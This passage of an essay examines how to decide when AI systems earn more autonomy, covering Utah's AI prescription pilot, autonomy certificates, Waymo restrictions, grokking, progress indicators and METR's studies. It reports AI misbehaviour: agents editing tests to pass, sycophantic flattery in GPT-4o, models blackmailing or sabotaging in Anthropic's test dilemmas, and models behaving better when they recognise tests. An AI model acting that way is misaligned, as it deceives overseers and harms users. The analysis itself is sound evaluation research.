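Utah's conditions are only partly fixed. The agreement sets the number of patients, which determines how much evidence to collect, but not how good the results must be. It lists benchmarks, such as how often physicians agree with the system, but sets no pass mark for any of them, and nobody wrote down beforehand whether 91% agreement would be enough.

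The state does intend to make a judgement. In April, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board asked it to suspend the pilot, which they had learned about only after the agreement was in place. The state refused because physicians were still reviewing every renewal. In *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), the Utah Department of Commerce promised that the system must show "consistent safety" before moving to the second phase, and said that the state could change or cancel the pilot if it missed its safety benchmarks.

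Without pass marks, the officials who approved the pilot can decide what counts as consistent safety after they have seen the results. They may well decide sensibly, and they seem to have been in no hurry so far, since the pilot was still in its first phase when the May results came out. But their process is mostly human assessment with a minimum sample size. A stricter version could require, for example, that physicians agree with at least 97% of recommended renewals and find no error above minor risk, and still let the medical board refuse approval if those conditions were met.

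Utah has meanwhile added pilots by three more companies, Legion, Nolla and August AI, to the experiment, according to Bruce (2026) in *Utah's AI physician experiment expands*. Written pass marks would also help the state treat all the companies equally.

### Certificates for AI agents

Most AI agents have no licensing body equivalent to the DMV. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, proposes that independent bodies issue "autonomy certificates". The issuers could be government agencies, nonprofits such as METR, or companies. A certificate would state the highest level of autonomy allowed for a particular agent in a particular setting.

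The essay defines five levels by the user's role. At the first level, the user directs the work and the agent helps on request. At the second, they share the work, and at the third, the agent leads but consults the user. At the fourth, the user only approves important actions or helps when the agent is stuck. At the fifth, the user can only watch the agent and switch it off.

To get a certificate, a developer would submit the agent with an "autonomy case", evidence that the agent will operate at a given level of autonomy and no higher. The certifying body would run its own private tests before deciding. If the developer changed the model, the tools or the setting, it would have to renew the certificate, with a faster procedure for small changes. This requirement is stricter than California's list of seven changes, which leaves out software updates.

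The essay also suggests finding an agent's level through assisted evaluation. The agent first attempts the tasks alone. If its success rate is below a chosen threshold, a user gives it increasing amounts of help until it reaches the threshold. Suppose an agent succeeds on 78% of tasks alone, 84% when a user approves its actions and 93% when a user also gives advice. It belongs at the fourth level if the threshold is 80%, but at the third if the threshold is 90%. The certifying body therefore has to fix the threshold before testing, or a developer could argue for whichever threshold gave its agent more freedom.

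The proposal's main weakness is that an autonomy case shows how much an agent involves its user, not whether its work is safe. An agent could ask for approval at the right moments and still do dangerous work that its user fails to notice. The essay suggests using the autonomy case as one part of a wider safety case, which seems right. Renewal could also become a heavy burden. A developer that changed its model every month would need 12 renewals a year, and a certifying body with that many applications might start approving them without much thought.

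### When approval becomes a formality

The essay raises the same concern about users at the fourth level, who may lose interest and approve whatever the agent proposes. Utah's agreement comes close to formalizing this kind of approval, because it protects physicians who rely on Doctronic's system from certain disciplinary action when they are only the "named prescriber" and have no contact with the patient. Drug Topics (2026) reports that in the later phases the AI will decide alone while a Doctronic physician still appears as the prescriber. A pharmacist who saw only the physician's name might assume that a doctor had considered the case, although the agreement requires Doctronic to label these renewals as coming from an AI system.

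It is hard to tell whether a reviewer is paying attention. One who has approved 50 promotions in a row may have had 50 good candidates, or may not have read the reports. An organisation can check by occasionally including a case that should fail. If the reviewer rejects all 20 of these test cases, they probably miss fewer than 14% of failing cases in general. If they accept five, the organisation knows that it has been relying mostly on its written conditions.

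Approvers also need the power to say no. Utah's medical board can advise the state but can't stop the pilot. The state has invited it to look at agreement and escalation rates, which are largely figures officials already have. Board members would add more if they examined a sample of complete cases themselves, especially ones where the AI and the physician agreed.

### Conditions that go out of date

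Conditions written in advance reflect what people knew when they wrote them. Michelle Mello of Stanford, quoted in TechTarget, warns of "scope creep", in which a company changes a system after approval without facing the same scrutiny again. A system that passed a test on 250 patients in January may run on a new model by June and still officially meet the condition.

If people can revise the conditions, they might weaken them to get a system approved. To prevent this, an organisation could let the approver add a condition at any time, as Utah considered doing with health records, but let nobody relax one until the next version of the system, before any results are in. Utah's agreement does not distinguish between adding and relaxing conditions. It lets the director of the state's AI office amend the company's safety protocol in writing, in consultation with the state's licensing division.

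Conditions can also become stricter than they need to be. If every serious error in the first year involved blood thinners, an organisation would have little reason to keep checking every renewal of a vitamin supplement. Reviewing the conditions on a schedule, perhaps once a year, would let it drop such checks without pressure from a particular launch.

### When to take autonomy away

A rule for promoting a system isn't enough to decide when to demote it. Throughout 2026, Waymo would have passed a test based on its average injury rate, but the DMV still had good reason to restrict it. Demotion needs its own triggers, which should be the specific events that people fear, such as a car entering a closed work zone.

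If a promotion requires both fixed conditions and a person's approval, the loss of either should be enough for a demotion. A manager who sees something alarming should be able to demote the system before its average falls, and a system that breaks a written limit should lose its autonomy even if the manager still approves of it. California's rules for self-driving cars work roughly like this. The DMV can suspend a permit immediately for listed reasons, including an open federal recall of the driving system, or because officials judge that there is an imminent hazard. The company can ask for a hearing, but the suspension stays in force until then.

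Large fleets will reach a trigger based on incident counts sooner than small ones. If a robotaxi wrongly enters one closure in 10,000, a fleet that meets 100 closures a day will have one such incident about every 100 days, and a fleet ten times as large will have one about every ten days. A rate per closure is fairer for comparing companies, but a plain count may be the better trigger when each incident could kill someone, because the larger fleet puts more people in danger.

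The hardest decision is when to restore autonomy. Waymo's own pause in May led to a recall and a fix, but the cars were entering closures again within four months of their return. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that the DMV now wants evidence that the cars can detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles. Under the rules, the DMV must lift the restriction once it is satisfied that the company has dealt with the problem, but they don't define how much evidence is enough.

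Ordinary freeway miles would be poor evidence, since few of them pass through a closure. Waymo should count closures instead, and it would need many, because a fault that appears at one closure in 500 has a 55% chance of not appearing in 300 encounters. The company could get most of those encounters without risking workers' lives by using simulations and closed tracks, then confirm the results on real freeways with a trained driver behind the wheel.

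## Does steady performance show readiness for harder tasks?

Giving a system harder tasks because its measured performance is high and steady assumes that it has learned the skill and that the skill will carry over. Both assumptions often hold, or nobody could train a system on one set of problems and use it on another. But the Wall-Jumper agent mastered low walls and then failed at high ones, and researchers have found several other ways in which steady, excellent performance can mislead.

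### Perfect scores from memorised answers

In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained a small network to fill in tables of arithmetic results. One table contained division modulo 97, a kind of arithmetic in which numbers start again from zero after 96. The researchers trained the network on half of the equations and tested it on the rest. Each number was given to the network as an arbitrary symbol, so it could learn how the numbers were related only from the equations.

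The network answered almost all the training equations correctly within 1,000 steps. On equations outside the training set, it did little better than chance until about step 100,000, and it took nearly a million steps to master them. The researchers called this delayed generalisation "grokking". Promoting the network for steady training accuracy would have been almost a million steps too early, when it had only memorised its answers.

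Testing on unseen equations avoids that mistake but can cause the opposite one. The test score stayed low and flat for so long that a rule based on learning progress would have moved training to another task. Sometimes that would be the right decision. On a table for *x*³ + *xy*² + *y*, the network memorised the training equations but never generalised in the time allowed, even when it trained on 95% of the table. Early in training, a network that will eventually generalise can have the same scores as one that won't.

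Power and colleagues chose conditions that made the delay unusually long. With more training data, the two scores rose at closer to the same time. Near the smallest amount of data that worked, removing each percentage point of data made the network take 40–50% longer to generalise, so removing five points would make it take roughly five to eight times as long. A steady training score is therefore less trustworthy when the exercises are few or repetitive.

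Similar jumps occur in reinforcement learning. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) describes language models of 4 and 14 billion parameters that made almost no progress on their programming tasks for a long time, then improved suddenly. In one run, performance collapsed when training continued. A theoretical analysis, *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (2026), predicts the same pattern when a learner practises tasks of mixed difficulty and each level is much harder than the last. A low score soon after a learner moves to harder tasks is therefore weak evidence that the move was a mistake, and a rule that quickly returns the learner to easier tasks could prevent the jump.

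Success may not last, either. *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking* (2026) reports that two small networks became much less accurate on test problems long after they had generalised. *At-Grok Is Not Converged* (Truong, 2026) reports that test accuracy can fall back to chance while training accuracy stays perfect.

### Mastering the easy exercises

*Chart-RL* (2026) bears more directly on when to move a model to harder tasks. It trained models to answer questions about charts. With easy training tasks, accuracy soon reached about 0.9 and stayed there, while with hard ones it started at about 0.2 and kept rising. On two separate sets of chart questions, training on the easy tasks made the model worse, and training on the hard tasks made it substantially better.

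The worse model therefore had the steadier training curve. It may still have been ready to practise on hard tasks, since it had probably learned most of what the easy ones could teach. The plateau was a good reason to change its training tasks, but a poor reason to expect good answers to new questions or to give it harder tasks in use.

This is one comparison, and the researchers didn't move a model from easy tasks to hard ones partway through, so it doesn't show whether a model that had first mastered the easy tasks would have learned the hard ones faster.

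### Success for the wrong reason

A system can also learn a skill thoroughly and use it for the wrong purpose. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents to play CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin. The coin was the only reward, and during training it was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers put it somewhere else, the agents usually ignored it and ran skilfully to the end.

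In goal misgeneralisation, an agent keeps its abilities in a new setting but acts as if it were pursuing a different goal. For example, if reaching a coin and running to the right are the same behaviour on the training levels, we can't tell from any number of successful runs there which goal the agent is pursuing.

The same thing happened in other games. An agent that had learned to find a yellow line in a maze chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time. Another agent earned rewards by opening chests, and each chest used up a key. It trained in mazes with twice as many chests as keys, where picking up every key made sense. When tested in mazes with twice as many keys as chests, it went out of its way to collect keys it couldn't use.

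An agent with the wrong goal is more dangerous if it is competent. An agent that can't cope with a new setting tends to get stuck, and somebody will notice, whereas one that copes well can do a great deal of harm in pursuing that goal.

More varied training helps. When the coin was placed randomly in just 2% of the training levels, the agent went after it far more reliably. But designers have to know which coincidence to break. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) found that varying the training worlds at random, the general approach behind OpenAI's robot hand, still produced goal misgeneralisation in simple grid worlds. Methods that focus on worlds where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible result worked better but did not eliminate the problem.

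### Rewards that rise while the work gets worse

In CoinRun the agent's reward fell once the coin moved, so a good enough test could expose the fault. Reward hacking is harder to detect, because the system does something its designers never intended and still scores well. For example, a coding agent rewarded when a program passes a set of tests might edit the tests, and its success rate would then rise to 100% and stay there.

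Less obvious versions can arise when another model supplies the reward. Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026) note in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* that models trained to predict human preferences can pick up simple patterns, such as scoring long answers or lists higher. A system trained on rewards from such a model can improve its score steadily by writing more.

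A reward that worked for one system may also stop working for its successor. *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) cites a finding by Pan and colleagues that making a model as little as 30% larger can cause reward hacking.

Moving a system to harder exercises gives it more to gain from cheating. If it honestly solves 90% of its exercises, a trick that always works raises its success rate by 10 percentage points. If harder exercises cut honest success to 20%, the same trick adds 80 points. A system that behaved well on easy exercises may therefore start to cheat on harder ones, and anyone watching only its success rate would think it was learning fast.

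### Two ways to pass the same test

Anthropic had a related problem when it tried to train bad behaviour out of its models. The tests used fictional dilemmas in which a model could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame somebody for a crime. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) compared several remedies on Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model that misbehaved in 22% of these tests.

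Training the AI on about 10,000 examples of good behaviour that closely resembled the tests reduced misbehaviour only to 15%. Adding reasoning about ethics to the examples reduced it to about 3%, and using nearly three times as much of this material reduced it to about 1%.

The researchers then tried conversations in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and the AI gave careful advice. Training on these conversations matched the best result with 3 million tokens (the word fragments that models read) instead of 85 million. The model was trained only to advise other people, yet it behaved better when it had to act itself, so the training carried over to a different kind of task.

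The two kinds of training produced almost the same test score, but the advice-trained model did better on a broader automated audit. Directly training a model to behave well in cases like the tests reduced misbehaviour on those tests but not in separate audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on such cases, almost never resorted to blackmail in the tests. In situations far from its training, it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5.

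A promotion rule that allowed 2% misbehaviour would have passed both experimental models. To choose between them, a developer would need to know how each one got its score, or have a second test that neither had been trained to pass.

The evidence comes from one company's work on its own older models. It also doesn't show that giving reasons is enough, because the quality of the advice mattered a lot. When the researchers left out a step in which Claude rewrote the advice to fit Anthropic's written principles, misbehaviour rose to 19%. Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test, so even varied tests can make them look better behaved than they are.

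### Looking inside the network

Supporters of automatic promotion can reply that these are failures of crude measurements. A success rate does not measure what happens inside the network. A better indicator might distinguish a network learning a general method from one only memorising, before their scores differ.

Nanda and colleagues built indicators of this kind for grokking. They trained a small network to add numbers modulo 113, using 30% of the possible pairs, and then worked out how the finished network did it. It had learned to treat numbers as positions on a circle and to add them by rotation, like moving the hand of a clock. To add *a* and *b*, it gave each possible answer *c* a score made up of terms of the form

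cos(2π*k*(*a* + *b* − *c*)/113).

Each term is largest when *c* is the right answer. The number *k* sets how far the hand turns for each unit, and the network relied on five values of *k*.

This knowledge let the researchers define progress measures, which change gradually while the test score is still flat. One, restricted loss, is the network's error when they keep only the parts of its output that use the five rotations, and it falls as the rotation method improves. Another, excluded loss, is the error on the training equations when they remove those parts, and it rises as the network relies more on rotation and less on memory.

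The network memorised its training equations in the first 1,400 epochs, or passes through the data. Over the next 8,000 epochs its ordinary scores barely changed, but the excluded loss rose and the restricted loss began to fall. The general method had formed well before the test score improved, which happened suddenly between epochs 9,400 and 14,000 as the network discarded what it had memorised.

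This is strong evidence that a flat curve can hide learning, but it doesn't yet give developers a usable rule for deciding when to move a system to harder tasks. The researchers had to study the finished network to learn which rotations to measure. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes this as the usual procedure, in which researchers derive a progress measure from the completed mechanism and then apply it to earlier versions. Nanda and colleagues also report that the analysis took a lot of manual effort, that their measures apply only to small networks on one task, and that they could not predict when the jump would come.

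### The local learning coefficient

Another indicator, the local learning coefficient (LLC), doesn't require anyone to understand the network's method. *The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman and colleagues, 2023) introduced it as a measure of how complex a network's solution is. If a network performs almost as well after small random changes to all of its adjustable numbers, many nearby settings work, and the solution is simple in this sense. A solution is more complex if it depends on precise settings, so that small changes make performance much worse.

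To define the LLC, start from settings where no small change would lower the loss. Let *V*(*ε*) be the volume of nearby settings whose loss is at most *ε* higher. For small *ε*, and leaving out a logarithmic factor that some networks need,

*V*(*ε*) ∝ *ε*^*λ*,

where *λ* is the LLC. Halving the permitted error divides the volume by 2^*λ*. If a network had only two adjustable numbers and its loss were *w*₁² + *w*₂², then *λ* would be 1 and the volume would halve. If the loss were *w*₁²*w*₂⁴, *λ* would be ¼ and the volume would shrink by only 16%.

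Nobody can measure this volume directly in a large network. The software instead samples settings close to the current ones and estimates

*λ* ≈ (*n* / ln *n*) × (average loss nearby − current loss),

where *n* is the number of training examples. This can be slow, since the usual sampling method needs many passes through the data, as *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) points out.

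Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026), in *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, found that LLC estimates made from training data alone tracked the onset of generalisation. In their account, grokking is a move from a memorising solution with a higher LLC to a general one with a lower LLC.

Elliott and colleagues applied the LLC to reinforcement learning. They trained agents to guide a mouse to a piece of cheese on a grid, where the cheese was most often in the top-left corner. The agents typically went through three stages. They first moved up or left at random, then headed for the corner and picked up the cheese if it lay on the way, and finally went straight to the cheese wherever it was. The average LLC was 28 in the random stage, 126 in the corner stage and 329 in the cheese stage.

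These results make it hard to base a promotion rule on the LLC. The better solution had the lower LLC in grokking but the higher LLC on the grid, so neither a high nor a low value reliably means that a system is ready. On the grid, the LLC also rose as the behaviour changed, and the researchers did not show that it rose earlier.

The corner-seeking agents also performed steadily for a long time. A rule based on stable performance could easily have promoted them to harder tasks even though they had the wrong goal.

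The underlying theory does suggest why such plateaus last. It predicts that learning will favour a simpler but less successful policy until the number of attempts, *n*, satisfies

*n* / ln *n* = (difference in LLC) / (difference in average return).

If the LLCs differ by 200 and the better policy earns 0.1 more per attempt, the switch would come after about 20,000 attempts. If the better policy earned only 0.05 more, the switch would come after about 43,000. The less reward an agent loses by using a shortcut, the longer it keeps using it, and the more stable it looks in the meantime. However, forecasting the switch with this formula would require knowing the LLC of a policy the agent hasn't found yet. The researchers also say the precise relationship between their theory and ordinary training is still an open question.

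### Warnings before the jump

Some indicators do change in advance. Xu (2026), in *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry*, measured how much the order of training examples matters. The method updates the network on one batch of examples and then on another, repeats this from the same starting point in the opposite order, and compares the results:

*D* = |*θ*_AB − *θ*_BA| / (|*s*_A| × |*s*_B|).

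Here *θ*_AB and *θ*_BA are the network's settings after training on the two batches in each order, and *s*_A and *s*_B are the changes that each batch makes on its own. If the order makes no difference, *D* is zero.

Xu set an alarm level for *D* in earlier work on modular arithmetic. The new study applied the same level to two other tasks: turning simple commands into sequences of actions and tracking how deeply brackets are nested. Among the runs that generalised, the alarm came before generalisation in all 15 bracket runs and 11 of the 12 command runs.

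This is good evidence of advance warning, because Xu did not choose the alarm level to fit the new tasks, but weaker evidence about false alarms, because only two of the 29 runs failed to generalise. Xu's formula for the length of the warning is also hard to use because it depends on when the network will generalise, which nobody knows beforehand. For command runs longer than about 39,000 steps, it also gives a warning period longer than the run.

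*Less is More* (2025) used the training data alone to estimate, roughly speaking, how many independent directions a network's internal representations vary in. This number dropped in the runs that generalised and stayed mostly flat in the two that didn't.

But an indicator that works in one setting can fail in another. In one type of network, Truong found that the more room the network's weights had to grow, the simpler its final representation was, with a perfect rank correlation of −1.0. Truong had committed in advance to checking whether this held more generally, and in a transformer, the type of network behind language models, the correlation was +0.14.

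*Detection Is Not Early Warning* (2026) found a similar weakness in small classifiers that read a language model's internal activity and are meant to warn before the model gets stuck repeating itself. On familiar kinds of text, the classifiers for two of the three models gave advance warning of more than half of these loops. On text from new sources, the main classifiers for Llama and Mistral still detected nearly every loop, but gave advance warning of only 20% of them for Llama and 12% for Mistral.

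Even the successful grokking indicators only predict how a network will do on unseen examples of the same task. None of these studies tested whether an indicator could predict success on harder tasks. It is reasonable to hope that better indicators may eventually make metric-based promotion work, but this has not yet been shown.

### When a metric becomes a target

Even if an indicator predicted success on harder tasks, it might stop doing so once developers used it to decide when to promote a system. They would then have a reason to raise the system's score on the indicator whether or not the system itself improved.

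An unready system can pass without anyone cheating. Suppose a team tests ten versions of such a system, and each has a 5% chance of passing. If the results are independent, there is a 40% chance that at least one version passes. The team will naturally promote that version, although it may be no better than the other nine.

Training can also raise the metric directly. This happened when Anthropic trained models on cases like its tests, and Kutasov and colleagues warn that such training makes the remaining misbehaviour harder to detect. METIS rewarded a model for predicting how much its own results would vary, and had a similar problem when that reward was too strong.

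Xu's experiments show that raising an indicator artificially does not always improve learning. Increasing the effect of batch order made networks generalise about 50% sooner on brackets and 32% sooner on commands, but made no difference on modular arithmetic. On the arithmetic task, a developer could therefore have reached a required value of *D* without improving learning.

Developers can partly guard against tuning a system to its tests by keeping two sets. They would use one to decide whether to promote the system to harder tasks, and would never train on the other or use it to choose between versions. If scores rise on the promotion tests but stay flat on the reserved tests, developers have probably tuned the system to the promotion tests. The reserved tests also become less independent each time a team changes the system in response to their results.

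### The experiment that would settle it

Researchers could directly test whether a metric shows when a system is ready for harder tasks. Before training begins, they would write down the metric, its threshold and how they will judge success. People who had no part in designing the metric would choose the harder tasks and keep them secret. Some of those tasks should change patterns that held only by coincidence in the training exercises, as moving the coin did in CoinRun.

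The researchers would then train many copies of a system with the same computing budget and assign each copy at random to one of three rules:

1. Promote the system when the indicator passes its threshold.
2. Promote it when its ordinary success rate passes a threshold.
3. Promote it at the times when a randomly chosen system under the indicator rule moved up, whatever its own results.

The borrowed timetable matters because an indicator might help simply by raising the difficulty at a sensible pace. If systems on that timetable do equally well, measuring each system individually adds nothing. The timetable would also promote some systems that the indicator would have held back, which is the only way researchers can find out whether those systems would have failed.

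The number of runs would depend on how much results vary. If final scores typically differ by about four percentage points between runs, detecting a three-point difference between two rules would take about 28 runs under each. That is affordable for small models but extremely expensive for the largest ones. Researchers would probably have to start with small models and then check the result on a few larger ones, since Truong's correlation did not hold even when the type of network changed.

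For systems already in use, a company could run a similar test in a sealed-off copy of its workplace. It would give harder tasks to agents that had met the threshold and to some that had not, and have people check every result. If the agents that had met the threshold did no better than the others, the company would have no reason to use the threshold to decide how much agents may do alone.

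## How accurate are human assessors compared with test scores?

That test would depend on people to check the agents' work, and people make mistakes too. In three well-documented cases from 2025 and 2026, human judgement of an AI system conflicted with measurements of it, and neither was right every time. Psychologists have compared experts with simple scoring rules for almost a century, mostly in medicine, education and criminal justice, and their results help explain these cases.

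### The update that felt slightly off

In April 2025, an OpenAI update made GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, sycophantic. The model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) traces the fault to several training changes that had each looked helpful on their own. One of them added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of its answers. Users sometimes prefer agreeable answers, and OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

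A modest change in rewards can start to push a model towards flattery. Suppose, using invented figures, that the main signal gives an honest answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while user ratings give them 0.5 and 0.9. If user ratings make up 30% of the total reward, the honest answer scores 0.71 and the flattering one 0.69. At 40%, the honest answer scores 0.68 and the flattering one 0.72.

OpenAI had tested the update with automated evaluations and an A/B test, in which a small number of users get the new version and the company compares their reactions with those of other users. Both generally looked good. Experienced staff also spent time talking to the model, which the company calls a "vibe check", and some said it felt slightly off. OpenAI relied on the test results and completed the release on Friday, April 25. By Sunday the problem was clear, and the company changed the model's standing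 instructions that night. It began restoring the previous version on Monday.

OpenAI has since called the launch a mistake. It promised to treat behaviour problems, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, as reasons to block a launch, even when the only evidence is qualitative and the A/B tests look good.

It is less clear how much the testers had noticed. OpenAI says the hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy, and that some testers were more worried about the model's tone and style. But Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, an investigation for *The New York Times*, report that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found the model too prone to prolong conversations and praise users extravagantly. Three employees told them that the team had set up a chat channel to discuss sycophancy. The two accounts could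 both be true if the formal test results left out those discussions.

A suitable test could probably have caught the model's sycophancy. OpenAI's launch process had no evaluation for it, although its competitor Anthropic had developed one in 2022. After the release, one user mockingly asked ChatGPT about opening a "soggy cereal cafe", and it replied that the idea had potential. A tester who vaguely sensed that something was wrong could have written 100 equally bad business plans and counted how many the model praised.

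The A/B test was also a poor check on this change because it measured, among other things, how often users gave a thumbs-up, which the new reward had trained the model to earn. Thumbs-up ratings are also human opinions, so the case is better evidence that trained testers can notice what ordinary users miss than that people are more accurate than metrics.

The review process had probably missed the same fault before. The version OpenAI restored dated from late March, and Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, said the last couple of updates had been too sycophantic.

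### How often are the testers wrong?

One correct warning doesn't show that a company should always listen to its testers. That depends on how often testers feel uneasy about updates that turn out to be fine, and OpenAI hasn't published how often that happens.

Suppose that 10% of updates have a serious fault, and that testers feel uneasy about 80% of the faulty ones and 30% of the good ones. When they do feel uneasy, the chance that the update is faulty is

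(0.1 × 0.8) / (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.3) ≈ 23%.

The company could still be 77% confident in the update. By the formula given earlier, it should launch if a bad release would do twice as much harm as a delay, which requires only 67% confidence, but wait if a bad release would do five times as much harm, which requires 83%. OpenAI had hundreds of millions of users, and finding out what was bothering the testers might have delayed the launch by perhaps a week, so it had good reason to wait even if such warnings are usually false alarms.

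### Code that passes its tests

In March 2026, METR published a study of how often AI-written code that passes automated tests would satisfy maintainers, the people who decide which changes a software project accepts. The study used SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real problems from open-source software, in which automated tests check whether an agent has fixed each one. Four maintainers reviewed 296 fixes written by five AI models, the newest of which was Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in 2025. METR did not tell the maintainers whether a person or an AI had written a fix.

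The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI-written fixes that passed the tests, even after METR adjusted for how strict the maintainers were. To measure that strictness, METR also gave them 47 human-written fixes that their projects had already accepted, and they accepted only 68% of these.

METR therefore divides each model's acceptance rate by 68%. If the maintainers accept 34% of a model's fixes, its adjusted score is 34/68, or 50%. On average, the adjusted scores were about 24 percentage points below the automated test scores, compared with 35 points without the adjustment.

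The adjustment is reasonable, but it assumes that maintainers sometimes reject good code and never accept bad code. If *q* is the share of a model's fixes that are really good enough, and maintainers accept a share *b* of the bad ones, then

acceptance rate = 0.68 × *q* + *b* × (1 − *q*).

If maintainers accept no bad fixes (*b* = 0), an acceptance rate of 34% gives a *q* of 50%, which is METR's figure. If they accept one bad fix in ten, *q* falls to 41%. The baseline is also uncertain because it comes from only 47 fixes. Its true value could plausibly be anywhere from 55% to 81%, which would put the adjusted score between 42% and 62%. METR's published margins of error don't include this uncertainty.

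Maintainers rejected 32% of the human-written fixes that real projects had accepted, which doesn't inspire much confidence in human reviewers. However, many of their objections were probably minor, since they rated the average human fix as 90% of the way to being acceptable. They were also reviewing old problems without the automated checks they normally use. Even so, one maintainer's yes or no is a noisy measurement, like a supervisor's single rating of a medical student.

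The tests and the maintainers also made different kinds of mistakes. METR had the maintainers review some fixes that had failed the tests. These fixes covered 27 problems, and the maintainers found that the tests had rejected a valid fix for only one of them. A failed test is therefore good evidence that a fix is bad, while a pass is much weaker evidence that it is good. A team could let the tests reject code automatically and have reviewers check the code that passes.

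The choice of judge greatly affects how capable a system appears. On these problems, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a 50% time horizon of about 50 minutes when judged by the automated tests, but about 8 minutes when judged by the maintainers' decisions. Both estimates are rough because most of the problems were short. Still, a manager who relied on the tests could have given the model tasks about six times longer than those it could complete acceptably half the time.

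METR does not claim that the models were incapable of writing acceptable code. The models had one attempt each, whereas a human developer usually gets comments and tries again. Better instructions might have prevented many of the complaints about style, and newer models might also do better. The reason for a rejection also matters when deciding whether to drop human review, because code that breaks another feature can harm customers the same day, while untidy code makes a project harder to maintain.

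METR also didn't follow the fixes after the review, so the study can't show whether the maintainers or the tests would have better predicted later failures. Maintainers decide what their project accepts, so their decision is the right measure of whether the code would be accepted, but it is only indirect evidence of whether the code would later have failed.

### Developers who thought they were faster

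People who use a system every day can misjudge what it does for them. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a METR trial with 16 developers who had worked on their projects for an average of five years. The developers listed real tasks from their work and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. Researchers then randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid AI. When AI was allowed, the developers mostly used Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, which were among the best models available in early 2025.

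Across 246 tasks, AI made the developers take 19% longer, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. They had predicted that it would cut their working time by 24%, and after finishing they still thought it had cut it by 20%. Outside experts' predictions were even less accurate, with economists expecting a saving of 39% and machine-learning specialists 38%.

These developers had some skill at predicting how long individual tasks would take. Their predictions had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times, which they also reported themselves. When the researchers combined those reported times, they found a slowdown that the developers had not noticed. A developer who does a task with AI never sees how long it would have taken without AI, or the reverse, and so has little basis for a general impression of speed. Some also found that working with AI took less effort, which may have made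 it feel faster.

The trial is strong evidence against relying on users' own reports of whether an AI system is helping them. It is weaker evidence about whether users can judge a particular piece of the system's work. The developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, so they did not simply approve whatever it produced.

### When the measurement stopped working

The slowdown estimate applied to early-2025 tools, and METR has since tried to update it. METR (2026) reports on a second trial, which began in August 2025 with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. AI reduced working time by an estimated 18% for the returning developers and 4% for the newcomers. Both confidence intervals include zero.

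METR considers even these estimates unreliable, and probably too low. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made developers less willing to work without AI.

Holding back tasks can badly distort the result. Suppose a developer has 100 tasks of equal length, and AI would save 5% of the time on 70 of them and 60% on the other 30. The true average saving is 21.5%, but if the developer submits only the first 70 tasks, the measured saving will be 5%.

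Timing the work also became harder. Some developers now worked on something else while an agent was running, or ran several agents at once, so they couldn't easily say how long one task had taken.

Partly from conversations with developers, METR thinks they were probably gaining more from AI in early 2026 than a year before. That is a sensible use of the available evidence, although METR itself had shown how wrong developers' reports can be. Its trial gave a clear answer one year but a doubtful one the next, because the tools had improved enough to change how people behaved. Any company that measures its agents against unaided staff could have the same problem.

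### Simple rules against experts

These three cases can't show how accurate people are in general. A much larger body of research compares two ways of making a prediction from information about a person. In clinical prediction, an expert considers the information and makes a judgement. In statistical or mechanical prediction, a formula or checklist combines the information the same way every time.

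*Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) describes one of the earliest studies, published in Illinois in 1928. A sociologist, Burgess, used the records of 3,000 prisoners released on parole and counted how many of 21 factors, such as the number of previous offences, were favourable for each prisoner. Three prison psychiatrists made their own predictions. They were slightly better than the count at predicting who would succeed on parole but much worse at predicting who would fail, and they left many cases undecided. Deciding whether to give an AI system harder tasks is a similar problem, and the failures are the most important cases to predict.

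The psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 such studies in his 1954 book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*. The statistical method did at least as well as the experts in every one. In 1996, Grove and Meehl reviewed 136 studies on subjects including medical diagnosis, success in training and business bankruptcy. They counted a study as favouring one method if its advantage was at least as large as the difference between getting 60% and 50% of predictions correct. The statistical method won in 64 studies, the experts won in 8, and 64 were roughly ties.

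*Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) reports the full analysis. Statistical methods were about 10% more accurate than experts on average, and substantially more accurate in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis. A 10% advantage is useful but not enormous. The result is impressive mainly because the experts so rarely won, even though in most of the studies they had all the information used in the formula and more. Experience and professional training made little difference to how the experts compared with the formula.

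### Good observers, poor calculators

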